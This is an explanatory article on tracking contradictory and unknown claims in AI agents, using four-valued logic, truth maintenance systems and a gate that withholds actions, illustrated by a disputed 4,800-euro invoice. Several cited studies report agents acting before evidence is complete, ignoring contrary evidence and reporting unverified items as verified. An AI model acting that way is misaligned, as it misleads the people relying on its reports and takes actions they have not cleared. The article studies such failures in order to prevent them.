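# Tracking contradictions and gaps in what an AI agent knows, to withhold or flag its responses

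## What the record and the gate do

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, that works towards a goal over many steps. Of the statements it takes in from many sources along the way, some conflict, some lack evidence and some are wrong. One remedy is to keep a record, outside the model, of what the evidence shows about each statement. Separate software, called the gate, checks the record before a reply or an action takes effect. It may let the reply or action through, send it back for revision, pass it to a person or stop it. The approach draws on four-valued logic, which has a value for statements with evidence both for and against them, and on the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored the reasons for each conclusion so that a program could later withdraw it.

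### How an early error spreads

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that use tools for memory, browsing and operating a computer to pursue a goal, often one that a user has stated in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for systems in which programmers fix the order of the steps in advance. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), however, uses "agentic workflow" for multi-step work that the model itself plans and carries out.

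Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans an action, carries it out (usually by calling a tool), observes the result, writes to memory and updates its belief state, which is its picture of the situation. They distinguish this from the true state of the environment, which the agent cannot see directly. Each new plan starts from the belief state, so a wrong entry carries over into later plans until something removes it.

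Longer tasks are more likely to fail even before wrong beliefs pile up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts with a deliberately simple model in which every step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting through *t* steps is *p*^*t*, and the success rate falls to a level *s* after roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 99% per step, an agent has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps and about a 50% chance of getting through 69. At 99.9% per step, it has a 50% chance of getting through about 693.

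The researchers then tested whether the error rate stays constant. Models kept a running sum of numbers from a dictionary, and the researchers planted wrong answers in the models' earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided the problem. That is good news for current agents, many of which run on such models, though reasoning presumably helps less with a plausible but wrong note from twenty steps ago, since the agent has no obvious reason to recheck it.

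*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failures of multi-agent systems, most of them on question-answering tasks. In the larger of its two collections of runs, the fault that led to the failure appeared a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

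A language model did the annotation, and the researchers have not checked it against human annotators, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. They also studied only failures, so they cannot say how often agents overlook contrary evidence and still succeed. Still, when a run did respond to trouble, the response never fully removed the faulty state. Typically the agent replanned and changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. This strongly supports keeping a separate record, because software can find and change an entry in a record, whereas a belief buried in thousands of words of conversation is hard to remove.

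### Four parts

The first step is to extract claims from the agent's output, its memory or the results of its tools. A claim is one statement that can be true or false. "Order 17 is open and the goods are here" contains two claims, and one may be true while the other is false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, a method that splits a text into sentences and has a language model decide whether each contains anything verifiable. It drops sentences that don't and removes the unverifiable parts of mixed ones, so "Thank you for waiting, the goods came on Tuesday" would become "The goods came on Tuesday."

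For each claim, the record holds an epistemic state (the claim's status given the evidence), the evidence itself, and a justification, which lists the premises the claim rests on. The system in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) keeps a file outside the model's context that links every fact to its source paper and marks it as supporting, refuting or neutral. The agent can reach the file only through explicit operations, so later steps do not gradually paraphrase its contents. *LEDGER* (2026) goes further by letting a language model only propose claims, while a core with fixed rules decides which are current and which are trusted. This stops the model from promoting its own mistakes, but the core still records a claim that the model misread at the start like any other.

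Conflict detection then compares claims about the same thing, which requires matching the subject and the time. Claims that order 17 is open and order 71 is cancelled do not conflict, and neither do claims that an order was open on Monday and cancelled on Thursday.

The last part is the gate, Anthropic's word for a programmed check between two steps of a task. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version for customer-service agents. The software copies the results of successful lookups into a structured record. Before any call that would change something outside the agent, such as a refund or a cancelled booking, it tests the call against hand-written rules. These check, for example, whether the order belongs to this customer, whether the goods arrived, and whether the agent has seen this payment method. The call then goes ahead, goes back to the model with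 the broken rule attached, or ends in a refusal. The gate doesn't block lookups. After changing something, the agent has to look it up again, because the record includes only what the agent has observed.

Across four domains, the addition raised average single-attempt success by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points for three models. But on the telecom tasks, single-attempt success fell for all three, in one case from 90.8% to 76.5%. The simulated customer in those tasks can also change the shared data, so stale entries may partly explain the drop.

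A gate withholds a response or action by not letting it through. Automatic blocking means withholding it without first asking a person. Escalating means passing the decision to a person, which can cause approval fatigue, the tendency of reviewers who see too many requests to approve them without careful review. Withholding can also be temporary. The execution layer in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) postpones a committing action, informs the model of the missing evidence and lets it try again, up to three times for the same target.

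### An invoice for 4,800 euros

Suppose a company asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,800 euros for order 17. The company's ledger lists the order as open, but the supplier wrote in an email that it was cancelled. A delivery note shows that the goods arrived. Nothing in the files shows that anyone verified the bank account on the invoice.

Each claim in this case has one of three states. A claim is *supported* when the record has adequate evidence for it and none against it, *contradictory* when the record has evidence on both sides and the conflict is unresolved, and *unknown* when the record has no adequate evidence either way.

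| Claim | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice asks for 4,800 euros | The invoice | Supported |
| Order 17 is open | Ledger for, supplier's email against | Contradictory |
| The goods for order 17 arrived | Delivery note | Supported |
| Someone verified the bank account | None | Unknown |

The delivery note alone can't settle the dispute about the order's status, because the goods may have left the warehouse before a cancellation or by mistake after it. The supported claim about the amount establishes only what the company was billed. Whether the company owes that sum is a separate claim, and its justification depends partly on the disputed status of the order.

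An unknown claim may still be true. For example, someone may well have verified the account without filing a record. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about its label "unsupported", which applies both to true facts missing from the evidence and to fluent falsehoods.

In a variation of this case, company rules require a manager's approval, and the agent cannot open the approval file. The claim "a manager approved this payment" is unknown, and the payment step is *blocked*, which means it cannot continue because a required input, permission or check is missing. In the original case, the missing bank check would block the step only if the agent could neither run the check nor ask for it, for example because the verification service was down.

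"Blocked" describes the state of a step, not the gate's decision to withhold something. If the approval file is inaccessible, the payment is blocked, but the gate should still let the agent tell the user so. In the original case, no step is blocked, yet the gate has good reason to withhold the payment while the order is in dispute. The field's terminology obscures this distinction. LedgerAgent and *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) both use "block" for a decision, and the latter's gate can allow, ask or block.

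Agents left to themselves handle blocked steps badly. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that coding agents facing persistent obstacles failed to act on the evidence they had gathered. They had sufficient evidence of the obstacle in 98.6% of runs, after about seven and a half steps on average, but tended to continue anyway. Giving them a tool for handing the task to a human barely changed how often or how quickly they reached that point, but made them much more likely to stop.

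Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, found something similar in tasks closer to the invoice. An agent asked to refund a duplicate charge should first establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it is refundable and that the amount is right. The researchers count skipping these checks as a failure even if the agent refunds the correct charge, because it acted on facts it had not established. They tested ten pairings of a model with the software around it, including some with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks calling for a single action, agents acted before the required evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they tried to act. When the evidence was complete, nine of the ten pairings acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

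The same researchers also effectively tested the approval-file variant. In 43 cases they made one decisive record unavailable to three of the agents, and the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs. In nearly all the runs where an agent acted, it also called the tool that should have returned the record, although the researchers caution that the call may have come after the action. A gate with a simple rule such as "no payment without a readable approval" could block actions like these.

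### Consistency, support and truth

An agent's claims are consistent if they agree with each other and supported if they agree with the evidence, but consistency and support don't settle whether the claims are true of the world.

A consistent set of claims can still include a false one. For example, an agent that never opens the supplier's email might write in its notes that order 17 is open, the goods arrived, someone verified the bank account and payment is due. These claims don't conflict, but if nobody verified the account, one of them is false and the money may go to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar problem with plans. Given a vague request, an agent may produce "internally coherent but misaligned plans", which would pass a check that only looks for contradictions.

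An inconsistent set of claims can contain the right answer. "Order 17 is open" and "order 17 is cancelled" cannot both be true at once, but one of them is correct. A system that deleted both to restore consistency would lose the correct answer, and one that kept whichever arrived last would be guessing. The contradictory state therefore keeps both claims and their sources until someone or something resolves the conflict.

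A supported claim can also be false. If a clerk typed the wrong status into the ledger and the supplier never wrote, "order 17 is open" has support but is false. NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of 230 financial tasks, separates support from truth by checking each claim first against the log of the agent's own run and then, where that evidence is thin or conflicting, against outside sources. It counts a claim that repeats an erroneous tool result as grounded, because the error came from the source. Further checking also showed that many unsupported claims were true. If the auditors had treated every claim without backing in the log as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the claims they flagged would have been false alarms.

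When it decides, a gate can test consistency and support, but it can assess truth only indirectly, through those tests. It can therefore make two kinds of error. A false block withholds a response or action that was in order. For example, a gate may hold up a supplier's payment even though order 17 is open and a colleague verified the account by telephone last week but left no note. A miss lets through something that should have been stopped. If a fraudster has forged the email confirming the new bank account, and a clerk has copied the number from it into the supplier file, the two documents in the record agree and the payment goes out.

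## Choosing which states to record

The simplest record would mark every claim as true or false. To handle the dispute over order 17, it would have to discard either the ledger entry or the supplier's email, or store both "order 17 is open" and "order 17 is not open". If it stored both, a program using classical logic, the standard two-valued logic of mathematics, could prove any statement from them.

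### How one contradiction proves everything

"The company should pay the invoice" follows in three lines:

1. Order 17 is open (from the ledger).
2. So order 17 is open or the company should pay the invoice. An "or" statement is true if either half is.
3. But order 17 is not open (from the email), which rules out the first half of line 2. So the company should pay the invoice.

The goods, the amount and the bank account play no part in this, and the same three lines could prove any other statement, including that the company should not pay. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. *Queries With Exact Truth Values on Concept and Role Atoms* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko, 2026) gives an example from a university database that lists Ann as an associate professor and as head of a chair. The database's rules make every head of a chair a full professor and forbid anyone to be both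 kinds of professor, so under classical logic it follows that Ann is a course.

Language models don't reason like this. Given a contradiction, they are more likely to accept one side or overlook the conflict. Many simple rule engines can't reason this way either, because they lack the step from "A" to "A or B". But a gate that uses a classical theorem prover to check whether "the company should pay" follows from its record would approve every payment once the record contained a single contradiction. For other gates, the reason to use more values is that a record with only "true" and "false" can't mark a claim as disputed.

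### Belnap's four values

The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a remedy in *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977). He had in mind a computer that answers questions by drawing inferences from a database, and he wanted to stop minor inconsistencies in the data from leading to irrelevant conclusions. His computer keeps track of what its sources have told it about a statement, which may differ from whether the statement is true. There are two things to check, whether any source has affirmed the statement and whether any has denied it, and the answers give four values:

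| Belnap's value | Evidence for? | Evidence against? | Nearest state in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (told true) | Yes | No | Supported |
| False (told false) | No | Yes | The opposite claim is supported |
| Both (told both) | Yes | Yes | Contradictory |
| Neither (told neither) | No | No | Unknown |

Belnap's values only approximately match the record's states. Belnap's computer counts anything a source tells it, whereas the record requires adequate evidence. An unsigned note about order 17 would be enough for Belnap's computer to mark the claim True, but the claim might remain unknown in the record.

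The four values have two orderings. The *information* ordering ranks them by how much information the computer has received, with Neither at the bottom, True and False side by side above it, and Both at the top. Panti's *Multi-valued Logics* explains that new reports can only move a statement upwards. "Order 17 is open" starts at Neither, rises to True when the agent reads the ledger, and rises to Both when it reads the email. It stays at Both even if the supplier writes again to apologise for confusing two orders. An agent's record therefore also needs a way to withdraw evidence.

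The *truth* ordering has False at the bottom, True at the top, and Both and Neither side by side in the middle. *Revisiting the Dunn-Belnap logic* (Blasio, 2022) defines the truth and information orderings exactly, treating each value as the set of truth values the computer has received, so that Both is {true, false} and Neither is the empty set. A value *x* ranks at or below *y* in information if *x* is a subset of *y*. It ranks at or below *y* in truth if *y* contains "true" whenever *x* does, and *x* contains "false" whenever *y* does. Both and Neither are not comparable in truth, because Both has more evidence for the statement than Neither and more against it.

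The truth ordering fixes how statements combine. "Not" swaps the evidence for and the evidence against, so it turns True into False and False into True, and leaves Both and Neither as they are. "A and B" has evidence for it if A and B each do, and evidence against it if at least one of them does:

| and | True | Both | Neither | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | Both | Neither | False |
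| **Both** | Both | Both | False | False |
| **Neither** | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| **False** | False | False | False | False |

"A or B" has evidence for it if at least one of the two does, and evidence against it only if both do:

| or | True | Both | Neither | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | True | True | True |
| **Both** | True | Both | True | Both |
| **Neither** | True | True | Neither | Neither |
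| **False** | True | Both | Neither | False |

These tables stop the explosion at line 3. Suppose "order 17 is open" is Both and "the company should pay" is Neither. Then line 2 is True and "order 17 is not open" is Both, so each premise has evidence for it, but the conclusion still has none. The email's evidence that the order isn't open doesn't cancel the ledger's evidence that it is, so the email can't rule out the first half of line 2.

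The drawback, as Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, is that one can no longer safely infer B from A and "if A then B" when the conditional is read, as in classical logic, as "not A, or B". The failure is the same as in line 3. It's therefore safer to program a company rule such as "if the goods arrived, the invoice is payable" into the gate as an instruction, with explicit conditions on the states it reads, than to record it as another four-valued statement.

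### The invoice as one combined value

Suppose the gate pays only if "order 17 is open, the goods arrived and someone verified the account" is True. The first claim is Both, the second is True and the third is Neither. Combining the first two gives Both, and combining that result with Neither gives False.

The combined statement is False even though none of the three claims is. False means that a statement has evidence against it and none for it. The email counts against the order being open, so there is evidence against the combined statement. Nothing supports the bank check, so there is no evidence for the combined statement.

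The gate correctly withholds the payment, but it would also have received False if the ledger and the supplier had both indicated that the order was cancelled, in which case the agent should reject the invoice. Here, the agent should ask the supplier about the order and get someone to verify the account, but the value False gives it no reason to do either.

A rule containing "or" can fail more dangerously. Suppose company policy allows payment if the order is open or a manager has approved an exception. The first condition is still Both, and the second is Neither because nobody has filed an approval. The table gives True for the combination, so a gate that checks only this value would allow the payment even though one claim is disputed and the other has no evidence.

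Other truth tables don't solve the problem. Panti describes a three-valued system, due to Bochvar and also studied by Kleene, in which any compound statement with an undefined part is itself undefined. That would keep the missing bank check visible. But if the invoice showed the wrong amount, the combined value would still be undefined, and the agent might spend an hour checking the account even though no result could make the invoice payable.

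Even for a single claim, the gate should check for evidence against it as well as evidence for it. Earlier query languages for four-valued databases could test only whether a statement was at least true, which covers both True and Both, so "order 17 is open" would pass even if there were also evidence against it. Bienvenu and colleagues add a way to test whether a statement is *exactly* true, with evidence for it and none against. They prove that for a widely used family of simpler rule languages, the stricter query is no harder to answer, in the worst case, than a query under classical logic. Blasio makes a related criticism of the standard logic, which judges an inference by whether there is evidence for its premises. She argues that evidence against should count equally. In her terms, one can accept and reject the same statement at once, so a gate should require acceptance without rejection.

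The gate should check the state of every claim that an action depends on. If "and" is the only operator in a rule, the gate can check the combined value first, because that value is True only if every claim is True. If the combined value is anything else, the gate should check each claim.

### Asking a model to verify and to refute

Belnap assumed that the sources would tell the computer "true" or "false", but an agent's sources are mostly text, which something has to read. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this. They ask the model whether it can verify each claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. A yes to the first question and a no to the second gives True, two yeses give Both, and so on. They ask each question several times, take the majority answer and store the result,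 so that a claim's value can't change partway through a chain of reasoning.

They tested this with six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on 800 question-and-answer pairs. Half the pairs came from GPQA (difficult science questions) and half from SimpleQA (short factual ones), with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They compared the two-question method with a single question asking whether the answer was true or false. They scored both by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a method identifies the true answers and the false ones. The two-question method abstained when the result was Both or Neither, and the researchers scored only the rest.

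| Test and models | Score, one question | Score, two questions | Share answered, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

The score rose by about 0.06 on average, but the method abstained on nearly half the pairs. It also used roughly twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and took 2.6 to 3 times as long. The single-question baseline had to give an answer every time, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard cases. A fairer comparison would let the baseline abstain too when the model was unsure.

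The abstentions are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the method in a record. About 30% of pairs came out as Both, although every pair had a definite right answer. Another 11% came out as Neither with the larger models and 20% with the smaller ones. On SimpleQA, the GPT models returned Both 59.0% of the time and Neither about 0.1%, while the Claude models returned Both 19.6% of the time and Neither 30.4%. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Allen and colleagues read Both as a sign of contradictory knowledge inside the model. That may be part of the explanation, but some models are probably also more likely to argue either side. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

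A label can also misidentify the problem. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, so the claim was labeled Neither, which suggests that evidence is missing. But Allen and colleagues explain that low doses protect the heart in some groups of patients and carry a bleeding risk in others. The claim is too broad, and splitting it by dose and type of patient would help more than further research.

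That case comes from a second test, in which the researchers built a knowledge base of 200 facts about medicines and 28 rules, some of them deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are non-addictive". Software derived 712 further claims from these, and GPT-4o checked each one. The system found 92 conflicts, including all 25 claims that a particular opioid was non-addictive. The conflicts did not spread to other claims, whereas in classical logic a single contradiction is enough to prove anything. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o. Because the false rules concerned well-known drugs, the test is better evidence that the logic keeps conflicts from spreading than that the method would find subtle ones.

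A model has no stored information about order 17, so without documents it should answer Neither, as Allen and colleagues expect for a made-up name like "compound7". They suggest retrieving documents and including them in both questions, but leave that to future work. For the invoice, this would mean giving the model the supplier's email and asking whether the email supports the claim that the order is open, then separately asking whether the email refutes that claim. The record would then store an answer about the email, which a person can check, instead of an answer from the model's memory.

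### Other sets of states

*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* uses four statuses for claims that a system checks against a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. A claim is *supported* if the graph backs it well enough, *contradicted* if reliable evidence is incompatible with it, *unsupported* if neither is true, and *out of schema* if the graph cannot express it. For example, if the agent writes that the supplier "is usually prompt" but the company's database has no field for promptness, the claim is out of schema. Searching the database again can't help with that claim, but it might well find a missing bank check.

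"Contradicted" here is close to Belnap's False, and the paper has no separate status for a claim with good evidence on both sides. Order 17 would presumably count as contradicted, since the paper gives reliable counter-evidence more weight than missing support. That is cautious, but it doesn't record that the ledger supports the claim. For a payment, the agent needs to know there are two sources to reconcile.

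The paper is purely theoretical, but it draws a useful consequence from the fact that an unsupported claim may be true. Suppose two companies have identical files, but only the first verified the account. A gate that sees only the files must make the same decision for both, so it will be wrong about the first company if it rejects unsupported claims and wrong about the second if it accepts them. Searching the files better can't fix this, because they don't contain the difference. The sensible responses are to abstain, search other sources or run the check. How much a gap should count depends on how complete the source is. A missing entry is strong evidence that no one verified the account if the bank-check system logs every verification automatically, but weak evidence if people write notes only when they remember to.

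A different design gives each claim a single status and adds separate flags for conflict and staleness. Staleness suits a flag because it doesn't depend on which way the evidence points. A ledger entry that was good on Monday can later be out of date, and so can a well-documented dispute. If staleness were a state, the record would need a stale version of every other state. Three yes-or-no properties that can occur in any combination require eight states but only three flags. Belnap's four values are equivalent to two flags, one for evidence in favour and one for evidence against.

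A rule can ignore a flag. If the status field reads "supported" and the conflict flag is set, the rule "pay if supported" will pay despite the conflict, and the bug may go unnoticed for months. It's safer to make conflict a value of the status field, so that a rule checking for "supported" excludes it automatically, and to use a flag for staleness, stored with the time of the last check.

"Blocked" is a state of a step, not of a claim, and the two kinds of state can change separately, so it belongs in neither place. If an outage at the bank's verification service blocks the payment, the block ends when the service comes back, but "someone verified the account" remains unknown until the check has run. Conversely, every claim about the order can be supported while an expired password blocks the payment step. If both kinds of state shared one field, writing "blocked" would overwrite "contradictory",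 and the agent would lose its record of the dispute as soon as the service went down. The record therefore needs a separate field for each step, naming the missing input, permission or check.

### Why not a single probability?

Recording a probability for each claim seems simpler and more informative than recording a state. The state "contradictory" gives a ledger that is nearly always right the same weight as an anonymous email, while a probability can reflect how reliable each source is. The gate can also use a probability to compare the risk of a wrong payment with the harm from delay. Several methods of detecting hallucinations already produce numbers, including semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning.

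The standard objection is that a score of 0.5 can mean either that the agent knows nothing about the order or that it has equally strong evidence that the order is open and that it isn't. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, raise this objection to any set of scores that must add up to one. They propose independent scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, each from 0 to 1. In their experiment, four GPT models scored five statements five times each, and the three scores added up to more than one in 66% of the 100 responses. They take this as a sign of states that ordinary probabilities hide.

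The experiment adds little to the objection. The prompt told the models that the scores need not add up to one. The researchers also wrongly compare the 66% with a chance rate of 50%. Three random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than one five times in six, so the chance rate is about 83%. The average indeterminacy score was 0.865 for both a logical paradox and a plain case of ignorance (whether the number of stars is even), so that score by itself couldn't distinguish the two.

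A probabilist can admit the ambiguity and still answer the objection. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 and that the ledger and the supplier's emails are each right 95% of the time, independently of each other. Reading the ledger raises the probability that the order is open to 0.95, and reading the conflicting email brings it back to 0.5. The probabilist says that, for a decision that must happen now, 0.5 before reading either source should count the same as 0.5 after reading both, because the risk of paying for a cancelled order is the same. But the disagreement should make the agent more suspicious that the ledger is out of date or that someone forged the email, because two sources this reliable disagree less than 10% of the time. Forgery would also affect what the agent should believe about the bank account. A full probability model would include all of these effects.

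The reply is sound, but it relies on a full model rather than one number per claim. Someone has to supply the reliability of each source and say which errors tend to occur together. One number per claim isn't enough because, as Panti points out, the probabilities of A and of B don't determine the probability of "A and B". If a payment depends on three claims with a probability of 0.9 each, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Belnap's tables don't require this extra information, but they leave out how strong the evidence is.

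Bílková and colleagues study a compromise that uses one number for how likely a claim is to be true and another for how likely it is to be false. If one source makes the claim 0.4 likely to be true and another makes it 0.7 likely to be false, the numbers add up to 1.1. A total above one indicates a conflict, and a total below one means that some information is missing. But two values of 0.5 could mean either an even split between belief and disbelief or a mix of half conflict and half uncertainty. The second version of their approach distinguishes these cases by dividing a total of one into four shares, for belief, disbelief, conflict and uncertainty. The paper's results concern proofs and computational complexity, so they don't show whether a language model could supply trustworthy values for the four shares.

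For most agents, the practical choice is to record states along with their sources, and to add probabilities where someone has measured how often a source is right. A company that has checked its ledger against the warehouse for years knows how often the ledger is right. It probably doesn't know this for a new supplier's emails, and a made-up probability would hide that lack of information.

### When an extra state earns its place

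An extra state is worth recording if it would change what happens next in some realistic case, and if the software can recognise it reliably enough for the change to do more good than harm. A gate that can only pay an invoice or withhold payment needs just two states, supported and everything else. Once the agent can also search, ask the supplier or reject the invoice, separating unknown, contradictory and refuted claims is useful because each leads to a different next step. "Out of schema" is useful if the system would otherwise keep searching a database for something it can't contain.

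The second condition is harder to meet. If a team can tell contradictory from unknown only by asking a model what it can verify and refute from memory, the gap between the GPT and Claude results suggests that the label may depend as much on the model as on the claim. The team might do better to merge the two states and send both to the same follow-up check. If the record lists documents, the software can check whether it includes any for and any against the claim, but the result still depends on reading each document correctly.

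Adding states can also create a need for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* explains that Belnap's four values are enough for a computer whose sources report only "true" or "false". If the sources are computers that each report one of those four values, the receiver may get any combination of them, so it needs 16 values. A computer that receives reports from that one needs 65,536. The same could happen in a team of agents if one reports that order 17 is supported as open and another reports that its status is contradictory. But no payment decision needs 16 states. If the agents pass on the ledger entry and the email instead of their verdicts, the receiver can work out the state itself, and four values are enough.

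## Recording what each claim rests on

If the cancellation of order 17 turns out to be genuine, the agent withdraws "order 17 is open" from its record. By then it may already have concluded that the invoice is payable and scheduled the payment. Neither the conclusion nor the scheduled payment mentions the order's status, so a text search for the withdrawn claim won't find them. Software can find them only if the record lists the premises each one depends on. Programs that keep such lists date from the 1970s, and several research groups adapted the idea for language-model agents in 2026.

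### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that works alongside a problem solver. The problem solver draws conclusions and reports its reasons, and the truth maintenance system works out which conclusions still have support. It stores each statement as a *node* and each reason for a statement as a *justification*.

The basic kind of justification has two lists of nodes. It is valid when every node on the first list is IN and every node on the second is OUT. A node is IN if it has at least one valid justification, and OUT otherwise. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, so it is always IN. The second list allows for defaults. For example, the system can accept that order 17 is open because the ledger lists it as open, unless "the ledger is out of date" is IN. Doyle calls a node an assumption if its justification depends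 on another node being OUT.

OUT means that a statement currently has no valid support, not that it is false. "Order 17 is open" and "order 17 is cancelled" are separate nodes, so both can be OUT or both IN, much as in Belnap's four values.

For the invoice, suppose that a colleague has now verified the bank account and filed a note. Then a clerk reports that the ledger is out of date:

| Node | Justification | Before | After |
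|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger lists order 17 as open | Premise | IN | IN |
| The ledger is out of date | The clerk's report | OUT | IN |
| Order 17 is open | Ledger entry, unless the ledger is out of date | IN | OUT |
| The goods were received | Delivery note | IN | IN |
| The invoice is payable | Order open, goods received | IN | OUT |
| The account is verified | Colleague's note | IN | IN |
| Send the payment | Invoice payable, account verified | IN | OUT |

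The system follows the links forward from the changed node, clears the label of everything that depended on it, and then recomputes those labels from the nodes it didn't clear. Clearing the labels first prevents circular support. Suppose the agent had also noted that order 17 must be open because its invoice is payable. If the system only checked whether each node still had a valid justification, "open" and "payable" would both stay IN indefinitely, each justifying the other. An agent that cites its own earlier notes can easily create such a circle.

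A node that loses one justification stays IN if it has another valid one. If a manager had approved the invoice as an exception, "payable" would have a second justification, and both it and the payment would stay IN. The system also keeps invalid justifications, so if the clerk had looked at the wrong ledger and withdraws the report, all three labels return to IN without anyone repeating the reasoning.

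Doyle's system can also trace a contradiction to the assumptions behind it. Suppose the supplier's email justifies "order 17 is cancelled" unless the email is mistaken. The problem solver reports that "open" and "cancelled" conflict. The system then follows their justifications back to two assumptions, that the ledger is current and that the email is right. It records that the two assumptions cannot both be true and retracts one of them. A program that undid its latest step instead might have discarded the bank check, which is unrelated to the contradiction.

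But the trace doesn't show which assumption is wrong. A program solving a puzzle can guess and try the other option if the first fails, but a wrong guess here could cost the company 4,800 euros. The agent should therefore use the trace only to find the conflict, and leave the order's status marked as contradictory.

### Several sets of assumptions side by side

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) removes the need to pick a side. Each node's label lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let L stand for "the ledger is current", E for "the email is right", D for "the delivery note is right" and B for "the bank-check note is right":

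| Node | Label |
|---|---|
| Order 17 is open | {L} |
| Order 17 is cancelled | {E} |
| The invoice is payable | {L, D} |
| Send the payment | {L, D, B} |

Since "open" and "cancelled" conflict, the system records {L, E} as a *nogood*, a combination that cannot hold, and deletes from every label any set that contains both. "Send the payment" keeps its label because it doesn't need E. The label means only that the payment would be in order if L, D and B were all true, so it doesn't authorise the payment.

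A gate could use these labels to withhold any action that needs an assumption in an unresolved nogood. The payment needs L, which is in one, so it waits. The labels also show that the question to ask is which of L and E to believe, since checking the delivery note again would not resolve the conflict. In Doyle's system, comparing the two readings would require relabelling the nodes once for each.

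The drawback is that labels can become very large, since even twenty assumptions have over a million possible combinations. Most combinations never appear in a label because the system keeps only the smallest sets and drops those that conflict, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially. That is manageable for one payment with a dozen assumptions, but it could become a problem for an agent that treats every tool result over several weeks as a separate assumption.

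### Revising beliefs without their reasons

Belief revision theory is about which accepted statements to give up when new information conflicts with them. The standard version, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, comes from their *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). It doesn't require a record of why each statement was accepted.

Suppose the agent accepts that the order is open, that the goods arrived, and that an invoice is payable if both are true. An accountant then reports that this invoice isn't payable. The agent must give up at least one of the three statements to accept the report, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM sets conditions on a reasonable choice, above all that the agent should give up no more than it has to. Many versions rank the statements by how firmly the agent holds them, so that it gives up the least firmly held first.

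If the agent doesn't record the reasons for its beliefs, this principle of minimal change can preserve too many of them. When the agent gives up "order 17 is open", it can still keep "the invoice is payable" without contradiction, and a method that preserves as much as possible may do so. Doyle's system would drop the invoice claim because its only justification is gone. For payments, Doyle's approach is clearly better, since an agent shouldn't pay an invoice it no longer has a reason to consider payable.

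The approaches complement each other because a ranking helps where Doyle's system has to guess. A company that knows its ledger lags by a week could rank "the ledger is current" below "the email is right", but it would still need to decide how large a difference in rank justifies acting without asking anyone.

### When a language model writes the record

The older systems received their nodes and justifications from other programs in a fixed format. An agent's reasons are mostly in emails, logs and conversation, so something has to extract them. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a symbolic engine, which is ordinary software with fixed rules.

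The model translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations. *Observe* and *resolve* commit a claim. *Hypothesize*, *support*, *undermine* and *revise* introduce a tentative claim or change the standing of an existing one. *Expand-awareness* adds a concept, and *question* stores an open question. The engine applies the operations to a map that records whether each claim still stands and which other claims it rests on.

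To check a proposed reply, the engine starts at the claim the reply makes and follows the links to every claim it rests on, directly or indirectly. It accepts the reply only if all of these claims, including the first, still stand. For example, if "the payment can go out" rests on "payable", which rests on an abandoned claim about the order, the check fails. The engine does this without calling the model, in time proportional to the number of claims and links.

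The researchers tested the design with five models answering questions about changing facts. In ReviseQA, a model judges a conclusion again after each of seven edits to the premises. In a test from MemoryAgentBench, a model reads a long list of facts, of which 35% to 40% are later replaced, and answers from the current ones. One version of the record used structured updates supplied by the benchmarks, while in the other GPT-4o extracted every update from the raw text. The comparison system searched the text for relevant passages.

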